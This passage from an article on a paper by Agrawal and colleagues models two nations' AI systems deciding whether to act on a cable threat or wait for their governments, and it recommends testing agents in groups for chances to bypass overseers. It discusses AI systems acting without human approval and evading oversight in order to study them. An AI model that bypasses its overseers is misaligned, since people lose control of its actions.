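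An earlier version of the paper has an example in which coordination itself protects oversight. Two countries' AI systems detect a threat to undersea cables, and each can act at once or wait for its government. In the payoffs that Agrawal and colleagues chose, each system gets 6 if both wait and 3 if both act. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each system should therefore wait if it expects the other to wait, and act if it expects the other to act. If *q* is the chance that the other waits, waiting is better when

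6*q* + 2(1 − *q*) > 4*q* + 3(1 − *q*), or *q* > 1/3.

This is a coordination problem, like choosing which side of the road to drive on, except that one of the two answers keeps people in control. A blanket ban on coordination would make it harder for the systems to reach that answer. Letting them tell each other "I will wait if you do" could help, if each could check the other's promise.

The proofs cover much simpler situations than the attack on Hugging Face. Except in the case where effects add up, the analysis is limited to two agents that choose at the same time, can't communicate and don't revise their beliefs. The advertising agents also answer to a single manager. Agrawal and colleagues expect several principals to make the problem harder, while communication could help or hurt. The lesson for developers is to test agents in groups, with real opportunities to bypass the overseer,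 even after each agent has passed the same test alone.
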